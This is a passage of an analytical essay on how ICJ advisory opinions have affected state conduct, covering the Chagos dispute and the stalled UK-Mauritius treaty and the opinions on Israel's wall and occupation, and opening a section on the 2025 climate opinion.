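Anadolu's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) attributes the American reversal to Britain's refusal to back Trump's war against Iran. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) cites both Greenland and Britain's limits on the use of Diego Garcia in that war. Greenland better explains the January post. The quarrel over Iran probably helps explain why Trump's opposition lasted.

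Neither quarrel concerned the terms of the treaty. Doughty pointed out that the text had not changed since American officials under two presidents examined and approved it. The treaty gave the United States a base with a secure legal title, which it had wanted for decades. This makes the reversal especially discouraging for Mauritius, which has no obvious concession to offer in disputes about Greenland and Iran.

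### From the defence secretary's statement to the December deadline

By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. When he and Trump first met, in New York on 22 September, Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal". Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said the next day that officials were reviewing the treaty and that they "can't go ahead without American support".

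Navin Ramgoolam, the prime minister of Mauritius, met Britain's national security adviser, Jonathan Powell, in London on 2 October. He told Powell that Mauritius preferred diplomacy but would otherwise take whatever steps its advisers recommended, including legal ones. A month later, at a Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda, he and Burnham agreed to work on a "shared plan" by the end of the year.

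It is unclear what Burnham wants to put in the plan. He told *The Economist* that he hoped to "recast the arrangement" to meet American concerns, perhaps borrowing from the agreement the United States and Denmark had since reached over Greenland. According to Le Mauricien's *Andy Burnham parle de Recast de l'accord sur Diego* (2026), he wants a deal that "commands American support" and that Mauritius and Britain also accept.

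Ramgoolam replied in the Mauritian parliament on 17 November that two foreign states could not settle the future of Mauritian territory between themselves, and that any talks about the base must include Mauritius and start from its sovereignty. Le Mauricien's *La bombe de Diego Garcia à désamorcer aux Chagos* reports that he is keeping December as the deadline for a "clear roadmap". He said his government had examined all its options under international law. Neither London nor Washington had officially responded by 23 November.

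He has also reminded Burnham of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which forbids a state to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty it has signed while ratification is pending. The article does not oblige Britain to ratify the treaty.

A new lawsuit is a more serious threat. Mauritius agreed in the treaty to give up its claims, but that promise takes effect only when the treaty does. If Mauritius sued under the law of the sea convention, Britain would have to defend its title even though a British prime minister had signed a treaty recognising Mauritius as sovereign. The treaty does not bind Britain until ratification, but it would be embarrassing evidence.

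Delay also hurts Mauritius. Britain cannot make the treaty payments without the legislation, and the Institute for Security Studies reports that Mauritius and the International Monetary Fund had been counting on the money to reduce the country's public debt. The war has also raised the cost of Mauritian imports.

By April a group of Chagossians opposed to the transfer had landed on Peros Banhos, an outer atoll, with help from Adam Holloway, a former Conservative MP. Doughty called the landing illegal and a "dangerous political stunt". The territory's Supreme Court had ruled against the 2004 ban on living there, and the territory's administration was appealing. In London, the Court of Appeal rejected a separate claim that the government should have reconsidered the islanders' right to return before any transfer. The judges thought it "nonsensical" to suggest that a government must consult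 people about leaving things as they are.

### What the government said it feared

The British government's explanation for agreeing to give up the islands starts with the Court. Doughty gave the fullest version to two House of Lords committees in June 2025 (International Agreements Committee and International Relations and Defence Committee, *Implications of the transfer of sovereignty of the Chagos Archipelago*, 2025). He listed the opinion, the lost vote in the General Assembly, the law of the sea judgment and the restrictions that UN bodies had since placed on Britain. He said Mauritius was very likely to sue again and Britain would have "no realistic prospect of defending" the case.

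Ministers also worried about what might happen before a final judgment, because international tribunals can order provisional measures, which are binding while a case continues. In Hansard's *British Indian Ocean Territory* (2025), Doughty told MPs that Britain would probably face such an order "in a matter of weeks". Like Starmer, he said that other countries would act on a judgment even if Britain ignored it, and he warned of problems with radio frequencies and patrols in the surrounding waters.

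If this account is accurate, the opinion contributed greatly to the treaty, because each later event Doughty listed depended at least partly on the opinion.

### Was the risk exaggerated?

Ekins argues that Britain was never in real danger of a binding judgment, because it has not agreed to let any court or tribunal decide who owns the islands. Ekins also thinks the 2021 chamber misread the opinion when it inferred that Mauritius was sovereign, and that if a later tribunal repeated the error, it would exceed its powers and Britain should refuse to comply.

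That last step undermines Ekins's argument that no tribunal can rule on sovereignty without British consent, because it advises Britain on what to do if one does. Britain is a party to the law of the sea convention, under which a tribunal decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction. Ekins may be right that a second ruling would be bad law, but ministers had to consider how likely it was, and nine judges had already reasoned that way. His real argument is that Britain could have defied such a ruling with acceptable consequences.

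He is more persuasive about the consequences. The government, he notes, has admitted to Parliament that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that co-ordinates radio frequencies, cannot interfere with British and American use of frequencies around the islands. The UN's civil aviation agency has no authority over military aircraft. The only concrete consequence he finds is the ban on the territory's stamps, and the American military carries Diego Garcia's mail anyway.

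The Lords committees had similar doubts. Their chair, Lord Goldsmith, told Doughty that an expert in electronic warfare thought a problem over frequencies was unlikely to affect such a remote island. Paul McKell, the Foreign Office's legal director, said he lacked the technical expertise to answer this. He suggested instead that other states might treat the surrounding waters as Mauritian and bring equipment close to the base.

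Doughty and Starmer had implied that anyone who saw the secret briefings would agree with them. In February 2025 the former foreign secretary James Cleverly told the Commons that he and his successor, David Cameron, had seen the same information and had not come to the same decision (Cleverly 2025). He has a party interest in saying so, and he opened the talks himself. But he was in a position to know, and his account suggests that the legal risk was serious enough to make Britain negotiate, though it did not make it obvious that Britain had to sign.

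The government's conduct in 2026 supports the same conclusion. In April Doughty still called the status quo "untenable", but Britain has kept it rather than ratify the treaty without Trump's support. Ministers evidently feared a breach with Washington more than a defeat in court. This does not mean that they invented the legal danger. They wanted to protect the base from court judgments so that Britain could keep running it with the Americans, and a settlement that the Americans opposed would have defeated that purpose.

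Mauritius has held off suing while it waits for Britain to ratify the treaty, so the lack of a binding ruling since the bill lapsed is not evidence for either side.

### Other reasons Britain might have moved

Geopolitical Monitor's *Britain and the Geopolitics of the Chagos Islands* attributes the opening of talks mainly to Britain's isolation after the vote to leave the European Union. France and Germany, which might once have supported Britain, abstained in the 2017 vote to request the opinion. Because this isolation began before the Court gave its opinion, it is at least partly an independent cause of the talks.

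Britain's heavier defeat in the General Assembly in 2019 is harder to separate from the Court's opinion. Prospect's *The Chagos sovereignty deal shows the UK's legal and diplomatic weakness* attributes the rise from 94 votes to 116 partly to the quality of the Court's reasoning and partly to Britain's weaker diplomatic position. It concludes that the 2019 resolution left Britain "little option" but to negotiate. That is too strong, since Britain refused to negotiate sovereignty for more than three years afterwards.

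Relations with Africa and India mattered too, but they do not explain the timing well. African states had supported Mauritius since 1980 without changing Britain's position. The Institute for Security Studies' *UK seems ready to return its 'last African colony'* quotes an observer, Meetarbhan, who thought Britain wanted to settle the dispute as part of a wider security arrangement for the Indian Ocean. When Cleverly announced the talks in November 2022, he recognised India's interest in the islands for the first time. Britain may well have wanted closer security ties with India as China's navy grew, but there is little direct evidence that this caused the talks.

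American pressure fits the timing better. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Britain was appealing to international law in response. ConservativeHome says there is "little doubt" that the United States was behind the talks, partly because Britain's position on Chagos was inconsistent with its position on Ukraine. Prospect writes only that "some suggest" American encouragement. Neither offers proof. This explanation also depends partly on the opinion, because the charge of hypocrisy was much stronger once the Court had found Britain's administration of Chagos unlawful.

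Talks began under the Conservatives, so the change of government in 2024 cannot explain why they started. According to Trevelyan (2022), in *2022 Speech on the Sovereignty of the British Indian Ocean Territory*, they followed discussions with Mauritius at a Commonwealth meeting in June 2022 and at the UN in September. Boris Johnson was prime minister in June and Liz Truss in September. Truss decided to open talks, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, endorsed the decision. But the change of government may explain why Britain signed, since Labour concluded a deal within a year of taking office, which Cleverly and Cameron had not done.

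American approval in early 2025 allowed Britain to sign the treaty but gave it no new reason to want one. When Trump withdrew his approval in 2026, ratification stopped, even though the British government's stated reasons and the treaty's terms had not changed. This is unusually good evidence of how much American approval mattered.

### What Britain would probably have done without the opinion

Britain's earlier offers to Mauritius are a reasonable guide to what it would have offered without the opinion. An MP reminded Doughty in April that Gordon Brown and Ramgoolam had agreed on a dialogue in 2008 and that officials had discussed sovereignty in January 2009. Nothing came of those discussions. In the talks of 2016 and 2017, Britain offered joint management of the outer islands but no date for a transfer.

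Without the opinion, Britain would most likely have kept making offers of that kind. Mauritius would still have had African support and General Assembly votes, but the law of the sea chamber would have had no ruling by the Court to rely on. The arbitrators in Ukraine's case against Russia had found Assembly resolutions insufficient on their own, so Mauritius would probably have lost its case against the Maldives at the first stage. British officials would then have had much less reason to fear that Britain would be next.

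Britain might still have reopened talks in 2022 because of Ukraine, India or American advice. It is much harder to see it offering full sovereignty over Diego Garcia by 2025. The evidence for the links between the opinion and a transfer varies a good deal:

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion increased support for Mauritius at the UN | Votes for Mauritius rose from 94 to 116 and votes against fell from 15 to 6 | Fairly strong, though Britain was also losing influence for other reasons |
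| The opinion led to the 2021 law of the sea judgment | The chamber based its reasoning on the opinion | Very strong |
| The opinion and the Assembly's resolution led UN bodies to restrict Britain | The ban on the territory's stamps | Strong, but the practical effect was small |
| These events led Britain to open talks | The government's later account and the order of events | Moderate, because Ukraine and American pressure also fit the timing |
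| The legal risk led Britain to sign the treaty | Doughty's evidence, against that of Cleverly and Ekins | Moderate, because signing also took a willing government and American approval |
| The treaty led to a transfer of sovereignty | None | It has not happened |

One piece of evidence for the fourth link dates from the time itself. In his announcement of the talks, printed in Hansard's *Chagos Archipelago* (2022), Cleverly said the two countries would negotiate "taking into account relevant legal proceedings". He did not name the opinion, and the phrase could be routine diplomatic language. But he wrote it before any British government had a treaty to defend, so it is harder to dismiss than Doughty's account.

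On this evidence, Britain probably would not have offered sovereignty when it did without the opinion, but the opinion alone was clearly not enough to bring about the offer.

### Effect without compliance

The opinion has so far failed to secure compliance, meaning conduct that matches what the Court advised. Nearly eight years after the Court advised Britain to leave "as rapidly as possible", Britain still runs the islands. Mauritius does not accept that Britain has any sovereignty to transfer. Citing the opinion, its acting prime minister, Arianne Navarre-Marie, told parliament in November that the islands have always been Mauritian under international law.

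The opinion has achieved a lot, if its effect is measured by conduct that would have been different without it. Britain went from having no doubts about its sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to signing a treaty that recognises Mauritius as sovereign, and three successive prime ministers after Truss, from both main parties, have kept negotiating. A later British government can refuse to ratify the treaty, but it will find it difficult to claim again that sovereignty was never in doubt.

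The opinion has had some effects that its supporters would not welcome. Doughty told MPs in January that English courts, noting the Court's conclusion, had treated the right to self-determination as belonging to Mauritians rather than Chagossians. He used this to explain why a referendum among the islanders would not have resolved the dispute.

An advisory opinion should be judged by both compliance and effect. Compliance alone leaves out most of what happened in London between 2019 and 2025, while effect alone gives the opinion too much credit, because the treaty has been signed but has not returned any islands to Mauritius or any Chagossians to Diego Garcia.

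### The consent that Mauritius still needed

Mauritius got around Britain's refusal to go to court, but it then needed Britain's agreement, which Britain made dependent on the United States. The Conversation's *Why Britain should immediately withdraw from Mauritius’ Chagos Islands* had warned that London was unlikely to agree to anything Washington could not support, and recommended bringing the Americans into the talks.

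The Institute for Security Studies argues that Mauritius gave away its leverage by promising for years that the base could stay. Once the Americans knew Mauritius would never threaten the base, they had less reason to help it recover the islands. The argument has some merit, but Mauritius had little choice. A campaign to close Diego Garcia would have united Britain and the United States against Mauritius from the start, and Mauritius would probably have lost India's support.

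The opinion covers the United States in one respect. The Court said all UN members must co-operate in the decolonisation of Mauritius, and an American president who blocks the settlement is hardly doing so. But none of the pressure that worked on Britain works well on the United States. It is not a party to the law of the sea convention and does not claim the islands, so a tribunal has no American title to reject.

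Mauritius may gain some leverage as the 1966 agreement nears its end in 2036. The Americans will then need a new arrangement for the base, which has become more valuable during the war with Iran because it is much further from Iranian missiles than their bases in the Gulf. Mauritius could offer them a secure title, which Britain cannot. But the agreement has ten years left, and Ramgoolam has given Britain until the end of December.

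## When the state refuses: the opinions on Israel's wall and occupation

After the Chagos opinion, Mauritius could press Britain through UN agencies and the law of the sea convention. Israel has never joined that convention, and it has rejected all three advisory opinions about its conduct in the Palestinian territory.

Israel is not a great power, but American vetoes protect it from Security Council sanctions much as its own veto would. The opinions on the wall and the occupation therefore show what the advisory procedure can do when a state refuses to comply and nobody can force it to.

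### What the Court decided about the wall

Israel's government approved the barrier in June 2002, during a Palestinian uprising in which more than a thousand Israelis died. Most of it is an electronic fence with ditches, patrol roads and a strip of smoothed sand that shows footprints. In 2005, about a tenth of the completed barrier was concrete wall. Israel calls it a fence, but the judges kept the General Assembly's word, "wall", because they thought the alternatives were no more accurate.

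The wall's legal problems came mainly from its route. In many places it ran well east of the Green Line, the 1949 armistice line that separates Israel from the West Bank. The ICJ's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion Finds Israel's Construction of Wall* (2004) notes that about 80 per cent of the settlers in the occupied territory would live between the wall and the line. The judges held that the settlements broke the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids an occupying power to move its civilians into occupied land. They thought that the wall severely impeded the Palestinians' right to self-determination and could make the settlements permanent, which would amount to annexation.

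The ICJ's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* also described the harm to people living near the wall. It cited UN reports that the barrier had separated 30 localities from health services and 22 from schools. In the encircled town of Qalqiliya, some 600 businesses had closed and a UN hospital had lost 40 per cent of its patients. The law of occupation makes some allowance for military needs, but the judges were "not convinced" that Israel's security required this particular route.

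The table sets the votes on the wall beside those on the occupation twenty years later.

| Finding | Wall (2004) | Occupation (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The wall, or Israel's continued presence, is unlawful | 14–1 | 11–4 |
| Israel must end it | 14–1 | 11–4 |
| Israel must stop new settlement activity and remove settlers | No formal answer | 14–1 |
| Israel must make reparation | 14–1 | 14–1 |
| Other states must not recognise the situation or help to maintain it | 13–2 | 12–3 |

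### One paragraph on self-defence

Israel had told the Assembly that the barrier was a measure of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Court rejected this in one short paragraph, concluding that Article 51 "has no relevance in this case". It described the article as covering an attack by one state against another, and Israel did not attribute the attacks on it to a foreign state. The Court also held that two Security Council resolutions linking self-defence to terrorism, passed after 11 September 2001, did not support Israel's claim, because the threat to Israel came from territory it controlled.

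The judges also considered necessity, a defence that international law allows only in exceptional circumstances. The state must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The judges did not think the route Israel had chosen for the wall met this test. They added that Israel had the right, "and indeed the duty", to protect its citizens by lawful means.

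Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, voted with the majority but criticised its treatment of Article 51. She wrote that nothing in the text requires the attacker to be a state, and that the Court had itself introduced that condition in Nicaragua's case against the United States. She also could not see why an occupying power should lose the right to defend civilians at home because the attackers came from the land it occupied. She called it "formalism of an unevenhanded sort" to treat Palestine as enough of an international entity to take part in the proceeding, but not enough of one for the ban on armed attacks to apply to it.

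Buergenthal, the lone dissenter, pointed out that neither Security Council resolution limits self-defence to attacks by states. He thought the Court should have examined the barrier segment by segment to decide whether each was a necessary and proportionate response to the attacks.

The critics are right about the wording of Article 51, but their reading would probably not have changed much of the result. Higgins herself doubted that building a wall, which involves no force, counts as self-defence, and she said Israel had not explained why its security required this route. Buergenthal accepted that the segments protecting settlements were automatically unlawful. The main damage was to the opinion's reputation, because Israel faced a campaign of suicide bombings and the judges had dismissed its central argument in a few sentences.

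Higgins also objected that the opinion was unbalanced. The judges found that the wall impeded Palestinian self-determination, but she replied that the Palestinians would not have achieved it even without the wall. She wanted the formal answers to state the duties of both sides, including the duty to protect civilians, but the Court mentioned Palestinian obligations only near the end of its reasoning.

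### The follow-up resolution and the register of damage

On 20 July 2004, eleven days after the opinion, the General Assembly adopted resolution ES-10/15, which demanded that Israel comply. The vote was 150 to six, with ten abstentions. Only 90 states had voted to request the opinion, so support grew by 60 votes after the Court gave it. According to the voting record in the UN's *Palestine question/ICJ ruling*, Britain, China, France and Russia voted in favour. The United States and Israel voted against, along with Australia and three Pacific island states.

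Some of this support required concessions. The European Union asked for a pause to consult on the draft. Liechtenstein then proposed amendments that called on the Palestinian Authority to arrest people planning attacks and affirmed every state's right to protect its citizens. The Assembly accepted the amendments, and the EU's members voted yes, though their spokesman said they disagreed with parts of the opinion and supported Israel's right to act in self-defence.

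The American delegate said that only negotiation could produce a lasting settlement and that his government was concerned about some of the Court's legal conclusions. Israel's delegate complained that governments treated advisory opinions "as if they were binding" and binding Palestinian obligations as if they were voluntary. His complaint about the Palestinian obligations had some merit. He also said that Israel would keep reviewing the wall's route, which it was already doing for its own reasons.

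In *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to set up a register of the damage the wall had caused. The UN opened it in Vienna after a further resolution in December 2006, and staff have since collected tens of thousands of claims from Palestinians. The register can record claims but cannot pay them. Payment would require Israel's agreement or a body with power over Israeli money, and the Assembly can provide neither. In 2024 the Assembly was still calling for a mechanism to handle reparations.

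### The answer from Israel's Supreme Court

Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court directly, and by September 2005 it had received more than eighty petitions about the barrier. On 30 June 2004, nine days before the ICJ gave its opinion, the Israeli court ruled on a petition from the village of Beit Sourik. It held that the army could build a barrier in the West Bank for security reasons, but that parts of the planned route were unlawful because they harmed the villagers disproportionately.

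In *Mara'abe v. The Prime Minister of Israel*, heard by the Supreme Court of Israel, the petitioners relied on both that ruling and the opinion. They lived in villages near Alfei Menashe, a settlement about four kilometres inside the West Bank. The barrier encircled the settlement and the villages, cutting the villagers off from the rest of the West Bank.

Aharon Barak, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, wrote for a nine-judge panel that the ICJ was the highest judicial body in international law and that its interpretation deserved "its full appropriate weight". He found that the two courts agreed on most of the law. Both held that Israel was an occupying power, that it could not annex the land, and that only genuine security needs could justify the harm to Palestinians. He found the ICJ's view of self-defence "hard to come to terms with", but left the question open because the law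 of occupation already gave the army the power it needed.

But Barak did not accept that the whole barrier inside the West Bank was unlawful. The ICJ had based that conclusion on UN reports, while his court had heard from army commanders, the villagers and independent military experts. He held that a finding drawn from different facts did not bind Israeli judges, who would keep examining each segment separately.

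The villagers won under that approach because the army had not seriously looked for a route that would protect Israelis while doing less harm to the villages. The court ordered the government to reconsider the route within a reasonable time and to think about leaving some or all of the villages outside the enclosure.

Barak's explanation that the disagreement with the ICJ was mainly about the facts is only partly convincing. Israel bore much of the responsibility for the gaps in the ICJ's evidence because it had chosen not to argue its case fully there. The two courts also differed on the law. The ICJ treated the illegality of the settlements as a central reason the wall was unlawful, while Barak declined to say whether they were legal and held that the army could build a barrier to protect the settlers either way.

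### How much of the barrier stands

The best evidence that the opinion did little to change the route is that the Beit Sourik ruling came before it. When the government approved a new route in February 2005, it said it had examined the implications of "the High Court of Justice's ruling", meaning its own Supreme Court's. Officials may have been more careful because of the pending proceeding in The Hague, but that reason appears in neither the cabinet's decision nor Barak's account of it.

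Israel continued to build the barrier. In 2005 it planned about 763 kilometres, of which 242 were in use and another 157 under construction. By the end of 2022, according to the UN's humanitarian office, the planned route was about 713 kilometres long and roughly 65 per cent complete. The completed length was around 460 kilometres, nearly twice what was in use in 2005. Most of the route lies inside the West Bank, where the ICJ had told Israel to take the barrier down.

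Israel moved parts of the barrier when its own judges ordered it to, but ignored the ICJ's instruction to dismantle it. An Israeli government could defy the ICJ with few domestic consequences, but could not do the same with its own Supreme Court. Some villagers got their fields back, mostly because of Israeli law, though the ICJ's opinion gave their lawyers one more argument.

### A duty that states did not know how to perform

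In 2004 the judges also told every other state not to recognise the situation the wall had created and not to help maintain it. They based this partly on obligations Israel owed to all states (erga omnes), including respect for Palestinian self-determination. They added that parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure that Israel complied with the convention.

Pieter Kooijmans, the Dutch judge, voted against this part of the opinion. He agreed that states must not assist Israel in maintaining the situation, but found it "difficult to envisage what States are expected to do or not to do" about the rest. Few governments had suggested that they recognised the wall as lawful, so a duty not to recognise it required almost nothing of them. Higgins supported the duty but thought the Court had explained it badly. She wrote that the concept of obligations erga omnes determines which states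 may complain of a breach, but does not by itself impose duties on them. In her view, the duty followed from the Court's finding that the situation was illegal.

Kooijmans's complaint mattered more in practice because the opinion contained no instructions about trade, investment or arms. For the next twenty years, governments could criticise the barrier, keep their ordinary dealings with Israel, and say with some justification that they were complying with the opinion.

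### The occupation opinion

In 2004 the Court examined one thing Israel was doing as an occupying power. In July 2024 it went much further and considered whether Israel was entitled to remain in the territory at all. It found, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible (Becker, *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices*).

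The law of war regulates what an occupying power may do until the occupation ends, but it does not forbid occupation itself. An occupying power can break those rules without losing its right to be there. The majority held that Israel had lost that right because it was using the occupation to annex land and to deny the Palestinians self-determination. Al-Shabaka (2026), a Palestinian policy network, points out that the Court treated the bans on both as peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside even by agreement.

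Shany and Cohen (2024) observe in *Another Brick in the Wall?* that the judges were almost unanimous that Israel's policies were illegal but much more divided on other findings. Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu agreed that the settlements were unlawful and had to be removed, but not that illegal policies made Israel's whole presence in the occupied territory illegal. They also thought the majority had given too little attention to Israel's security.

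The best legal argument available to Israel and the United States is that the Security Council's framework since 1967 has linked withdrawal to peace and security. An American lawyer made this argument at the hearings, telling the Court that it should not find Israel obliged to withdraw immediately and unconditionally. Israel removed its soldiers and settlers from inside Gaza in 2005, and Hamas later took over the territory and attacked Israel from it in October 2023. An Israeli government could reasonably ask how the judges expected it to leave the West Bank without the same result.

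Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that a few judges, including Nolte and Cleveland, would have qualified Israel's duty to leave "as rapidly as possible". It argues against making withdrawal wait for negotiations, because the Palestinians' right to self-determination would then depend on the consent of the state denying it to them. This is a good argument against indefinite delay, but it does not show that an immediate withdrawal would be safe, and the majority said little about how Israel should carry one out.

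The objection does not apply to the settlements. Moving civilians into the West Bank gives the army more people to protect. Of the judges most sympathetic to Israel's security concerns, all but Sebutinde voted that settlement building had to stop. Israel could have complied with that part of the opinion without withdrawing any troops.

### The twelve-month deadline

On 18 September 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution ES-10/24, demanding that Israel end its unlawful presence "no later than 12 months" after the vote. UN Watch, an advocacy group critical of the resolution, records 124 votes in favour, 14 against and 43 abstentions. France voted for it and Britain abstained.

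Support was lower than for ES-10/15, which 150 states had voted for. The opinion was more controversial this time, but the resolution was also more demanding, because governments that voted for it were committing themselves to act on their own trade. It asked states to take steps to stop importing settlement goods, and to stop supplying arms if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that Israel might use them in the occupied territory.

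Israel did not comply by the deadline of 18 September 2025, and during that year it approved more settlement building. In May its cabinet approved 22 new settlements in the West Bank. In August its planners approved about 3,400 homes in E1, an area east of Jerusalem where construction would nearly divide the northern West Bank from the south. The finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said the project would bury the idea of a Palestinian state.

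The Hague Insider's *Netherlands backs ICJ ruling* (2026) reports that Israel has begun a new process for registering land in the West Bank. The Dutch government has warned that Palestinians could lose land if their historical ownership documents are missing or Israeli officials reject them. Registering title is normally a job for a permanent government rather than a temporary occupier, so the process points towards the annexation that the Court condemned.

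### The opinion on UN agencies

Israel was also in conflict with the UN. In October 2024 its parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, one prohibiting the agency's activities and the other barring Israeli officials from dealing with it. Israel accused UNRWA of employing members of Hamas, and the UN had dismissed several employees who may have taken part in the October 2023 attack.

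The Court advised in October 2025 that Israel must let essential supplies reach the people of the territory and must co-operate in good faith with the UN, including UNRWA. The vote on co-operation was ten to one, according to Global Issues' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025). The judges did not think Israel had proved its allegations about the agency as a whole. An occupying power has some freedom to choose between relief organisations, but the judges found that nobody could replace UNRWA in Gaza at short notice.

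The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the opinion "very important" and hoped it would help the UN bring more aid into Gaza after the recent ceasefire. Israel's foreign ministry rejected it as an attempt to impose political measures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*. The US State Department also dismissed it as politicised.

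This opinion was less useful than the 2024 one for putting pressure on Israel through other governments. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025), the judges noted that the Assembly had asked them to identify Israel's obligations, not the legal consequences of its conduct. 137 states had voted for this narrower question, but it gave the Court no occasion to add to what it had said in 2024 about other states' duties.

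### What other governments did because of the opinion

The 2024 opinion largely met Kooijmans's complaint by giving states instructions that a trade ministry official can apply. The Court told states to distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, to avoid trade that could entrench the occupation, and to prevent trade and investment that help maintain it.

The limits of states' duties are still in dispute. According to Al-Shabaka, some scholars think states must stop contributing to Israel's war economy as a whole, while others think the Court kept mainly to duties of abstention. The second reading is closer to what the judges wrote, because they tied the duties to the occupied territory and did not call for a boycott of Israel.

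Ireland is the clearest example of a government changing its position because of the opinion. In 2018 an independent senator introduced a bill to ban settlement goods, and the government opposed it, arguing that trade policy belonged to the European Union. After July 2024 ministers said the opinion had changed the legal context, since EU law allows national exceptions on grounds of public policy. In June 2025 they published their own draft ban. It would affect little trade, because Ireland had imported less than €1 million worth of such goods over four years.

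Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, gets advice from an ethics council on which companies to avoid. In August 2024 the council adopted a stricter standard for companies operating in the settlements, partly because of the opinion. That December the fund announced that it had sold its shares in Bezeq, an Israeli telecommunications company that serves the settlements.

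In both places, someone already had a decision to make and was looking for legal guidance, as the Universal Postal Union had been with the Chagos stamps. The opinion had the most effect on lawyers and officials who wanted to follow the law but had been unsure what it required.

The European Union, a much larger market, has found the question harder. It already denied settlement goods its lower tariffs and required labels showing their origin, but it had not banned them. Human Rights Watch's *Banning EU Trade with Israeli Settlements Is Not an "Option"* (2026) argues that the law requires a ban and that EU leaders have lacked only the will to comply. Rose (2026), in *Legal battles hold fate of EU trade with Israeli settlements*, describes phone-free meetings in Brussels that July where ambassadors argued over the matter.

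The choice of legal procedure could decide whether the EU adopts a ban. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government, while most trade measures need only a qualified majority. If a ban counts as a sanction, one government friendly to Israel can block it. The opinion helps supporters argue that a ban would bring EU trade into line with the law, which is easier to defend as the reason for a trade measure than a wish to punish Israel.

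A sympathetic state may still stop short of a ban, as the Dutch government has. The Hague Insider reports that the government supports the Court's findings and has intervened diplomatically in a long-running dispute over a Palestinian family's land. The intervention may help the family, but it does not stop land registration elsewhere.

### What the Gaza war explains better

Governments would probably have taken many of the best-known measures against Israel since 2024 without the opinion, because they were responding to the killing of tens of thousands of Palestinians in the Gaza war.

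Arms decisions are the clearest case of governments acting mainly for reasons other than the opinion. Britain suspended about 30 export licences in September 2024, six weeks after the opinion, but the reason it gave was the risk that Israel would use the equipment to violate the laws of war in Gaza. Germany stopped approving exports of arms for use in Gaza in August 2025, when Israel decided to take Gaza City, and lifted the restriction that November, after the ceasefire. Israel's presence in the West Bank was just as unlawful in November as in August, so the opinion cannot have been Germany's main reason.

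Recognition of Palestine is also weak evidence of the Court's influence. Ireland, Norway and Spain recognised it in May 2024, before the Court gave its opinion. Britain and France followed in September 2025, but the British government had presented recognition largely as a response to the suffering in Gaza and Israel's refusal to accept a ceasefire. The Court had not told any state to recognise Palestine. The duty of non-recognition concerns Israel's claims to the territory, and a government can fulfil it without recognising a Palestinian state.

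Spain's decree of September 2025 had more than one cause. It banned settlement goods, in line with the opinion, but it also imposed an arms embargo, and its title refers to genocide in Gaza. Slovenia banned settlement goods in August 2025, when anger about the war was at its height. The opinion probably influenced the form of these measures, since a government punishing Israel over Gaza had no obvious reason to single out goods from the West Bank.

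Campaigners have won little in domestic courts. In December 2024 a Dutch court rejected demands by Palestinian and Dutch organisations for an end to arms exports and to trade that supports the settlements, leaving such choices largely to the government. In June 2025, in a case mainly about Gaza, the English High Court refused to stop the supply of British parts for F-35 fighter aircraft that might reach Israel. Judges in both countries remained reluctant to take over foreign and defence policy despite an advisory opinion from the ICJ.

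Nicaragua's case accusing Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza has more potential, because it could end in a binding judgment against a state that supports Israel. Nicaragua sued in March 2024, before the occupation opinion, so the opinion did not prompt the case. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

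Germany's optional-clause declaration covers only disputes about situations or facts later than April 2008. Adel (2026), in *Temporality and Third-State Responsibility in Prolonged Occupations*, asks how a court should apply such a limit to an occupation that has lasted for decades and whose legal character has changed. The relevant fact could be the occupation itself, which began in 1967, or German support for an occupation that later became unlawful, which would make the case look much more recent. Nicaragua also has to overcome the rule about absent states, because the judges could hardly condemn Germany's assistance without ruling on Israel's conduct.

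### Who changed their conduct

The opinions have had almost no visible effect on Israel. It built much more of the wall after 2004 and approved more settlements after 2024. It did change the wall's route, but under orders from its own Supreme Court. Israel might have gone further without the opinions, for example by formally annexing the West Bank, but there is little evidence that the Court restrained it.

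The effect on other states is real but modest. Irish ministers and Norway's ethics council reconsidered their positions because of the 2024 opinion, and supporters of an EU ban now have a stronger legal case. Al-Shabaka, which wants much more from governments, thinks these duties of other states are the most important practical result of the Court's work on Palestine. That seems right, although so far the duties have mostly affected small amounts of trade with the settlements and have cost Israel's economy very little.

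Governments that were already critical of Israel have done most of what the Court asked for in its opinion. The United States, which supplies most of Israel's imported weapons and protects it in the Security Council, has done none of it.

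## When the question is put to every state: the climate opinion

Vanuatu and its partners asked the Court in 2023 about the obligations of all states, so no government could complain that the judges were settling its dispute without its consent. The judges mention no such complaint in their opinion of 23 July 2025, and they took only six paragraphs to decide that they should answer. The one doubt they record came from a participant who feared that they would make new law. They replied that the Court states existing law, though it sometimes has to specify a rule's scope.

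All five great powers filed written statements and sent lawyers to the hearings in December 2024. So did Saudi Arabia, Iran and Kuwait, and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC also filed a statement. According to SDG News' *UN's Top Court Warns States Face Legal Consequences for Climate Harm*, 96 states and 11 international organisations were at the hearings. The large emitters could not object that they had not consented, so they argued about the law itself.

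The judges also had little difficulty with the facts. A week before the hearings, they met scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. The participants agreed that those reports were the best available science. Since the Assembly had not asked who had broken the law, the judges did not have to decide what any one government had done or known.

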